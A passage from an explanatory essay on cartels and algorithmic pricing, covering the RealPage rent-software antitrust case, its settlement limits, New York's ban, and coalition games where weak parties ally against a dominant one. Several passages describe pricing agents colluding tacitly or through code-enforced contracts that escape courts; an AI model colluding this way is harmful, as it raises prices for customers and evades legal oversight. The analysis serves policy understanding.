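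If a cartel agreement is void, its members face the dilemma again. Bakery B could make its promise of help credible by leaving a deposit with a notary. But if a court would order the notary to return the deposit even after B broke the promise, B would again gain by taking A's help and giving none. Competition authorities also make betrayal more attractive by offering immunity to the first member that reports a cartel.

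But a legally void contract can still be enforced between software agents. If the program that runs a market blocks every action except the promised one, neither agent needs a court to enforce the deal. To prevent such a deal, the authorities would have to punish the firms or stop the market's operator from enforcing it.

Neither the Sherman Act nor Article 101 mentions algorithms, so courts have to apply the general rules. The main recent American case concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued the company in August 2024. According to Baker McKenzie (2025), the complaint alleged that RealPage used confidential information from competing landlords to set rents, and that the agreements to share this information helped align the landlords' pricing.

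These alleged agreements ran through a common supplier, so the landlords didn't have to contract with each other directly. Hughes and colleagues propose something similar for learning agents, where allies could defer to a central agent.

RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025, without a trial or an admission of wrongdoing, and a federal judge approved the deal in May 2026, as Dixon reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets detailed limits on the software:

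- When it recommends a rent, it may not use confidential data from other owners' buildings. There is a narrow exception for buildings with less than two years of records, which may borrow data from outside their own metropolitan area.
- RealPage may train its models on rival owners' confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases.
- If the software limits how far a recommended rent can move from one day to the next, the limit has to be the same for cuts as for increases.
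- RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting its recommendations. The software may accept them automatically only within limits that each landlord has set.

The restrictions on data make it harder for landlords to coordinate through the software, and the last rule keeps them free to undercut each other. A landlord that automatically accepts every recommendation is a little like an agent whose contract masks its moves, except that the landlord can turn automatic acceptance off.

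Other parts of the litigation have also ended in settlements. Courthouse News reports that a judge approved the federal government's settlement with Greystar, which manages over 820,000 rental units, and that Greystar agreed to pay nine states $7 million. The Colorado Attorney General's *LivCor Consent Judgment* (2026), filed in June, resolves several states' claims against another landlord. The states have argued that their case against RealPage should continue despite the company's federal settlement, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. In November 2026 a federal court approved nearly $360 million in settlements for renters, according to Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026).

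Settlements show what companies will accept to end a case, but they don't establish whether the software broke the law. RealPage is also an easier case than one involving pricing programs that each learn from their own profits. Section 1 requires an agreement, and such programs can keep prices high without exchanging a message, which leaves a prosecutor little evidence of one. Agents with a contract channel, by contrast, would create a written record of an agreement with every matched offer.

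Patterson Belknap's *The Uncertain Fate of Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes how New York State has tried to avoid the problem by banning algorithmic pricing in the rental market. In January 2026 RealPage was asking a court to block the law. A ban is easier to enforce than a rule that depends on finding an agreement, but it may stop landlords from using software to fill empty flats without coordinating with anyone.

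### When weak players ally against a strong one

An alliance that harms an outsider isn't necessarily bad. For example, a parliament might have 100 seats split among three parties, of which A is the largest, and need 51 votes to decide how to spend a budget.

| Seats of A, B and C | Pairs with a majority | Core |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 30, 20 | A and B, A and C | A gets everything |
| 49, 30, 21 | Any two | Empty |

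In the first parliament, A has no majority, but it has a veto because nobody can win without it. B and C have to compete for A's support, and whichever one A leaves out can offer to accept less. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *The Core*, give the general result for games in which a group wins either everything or nothing. If no player has a veto, the core is empty. Otherwise, every division in the core gives nothing to the players without a veto.

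In the second parliament A has lost one seat, and B and C can govern without it. A now has to offer one of them enough to prevent that. The division is less stable, but the largest party no longer gets everything. If a rule stopped B and C from making a pact, A would be as strong as it was with 50 seats. A ban on alliances can therefore help whoever is already dominant.

Similarly, if sharing a van lets two small bakeries charge less, a dominant rival may have to cut its own prices, and customers gain from the alliance. American law partly exempts trade unions and farmers' cooperatives from competition rules, so workers and small farmers can bargain collectively with much larger buyers.

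Agreements between small firms can still do harm, because an alliance's purpose matters more than the size of its members. If the two bakeries agreed to raise their prices instead, their customers would pay more and the dominant bakery could more easily raise its own prices.

The renters in the RealPage litigation formed a useful kind of alliance by suing the landlords as a class. Few renters would have had enough at stake to bring such a large case alone.
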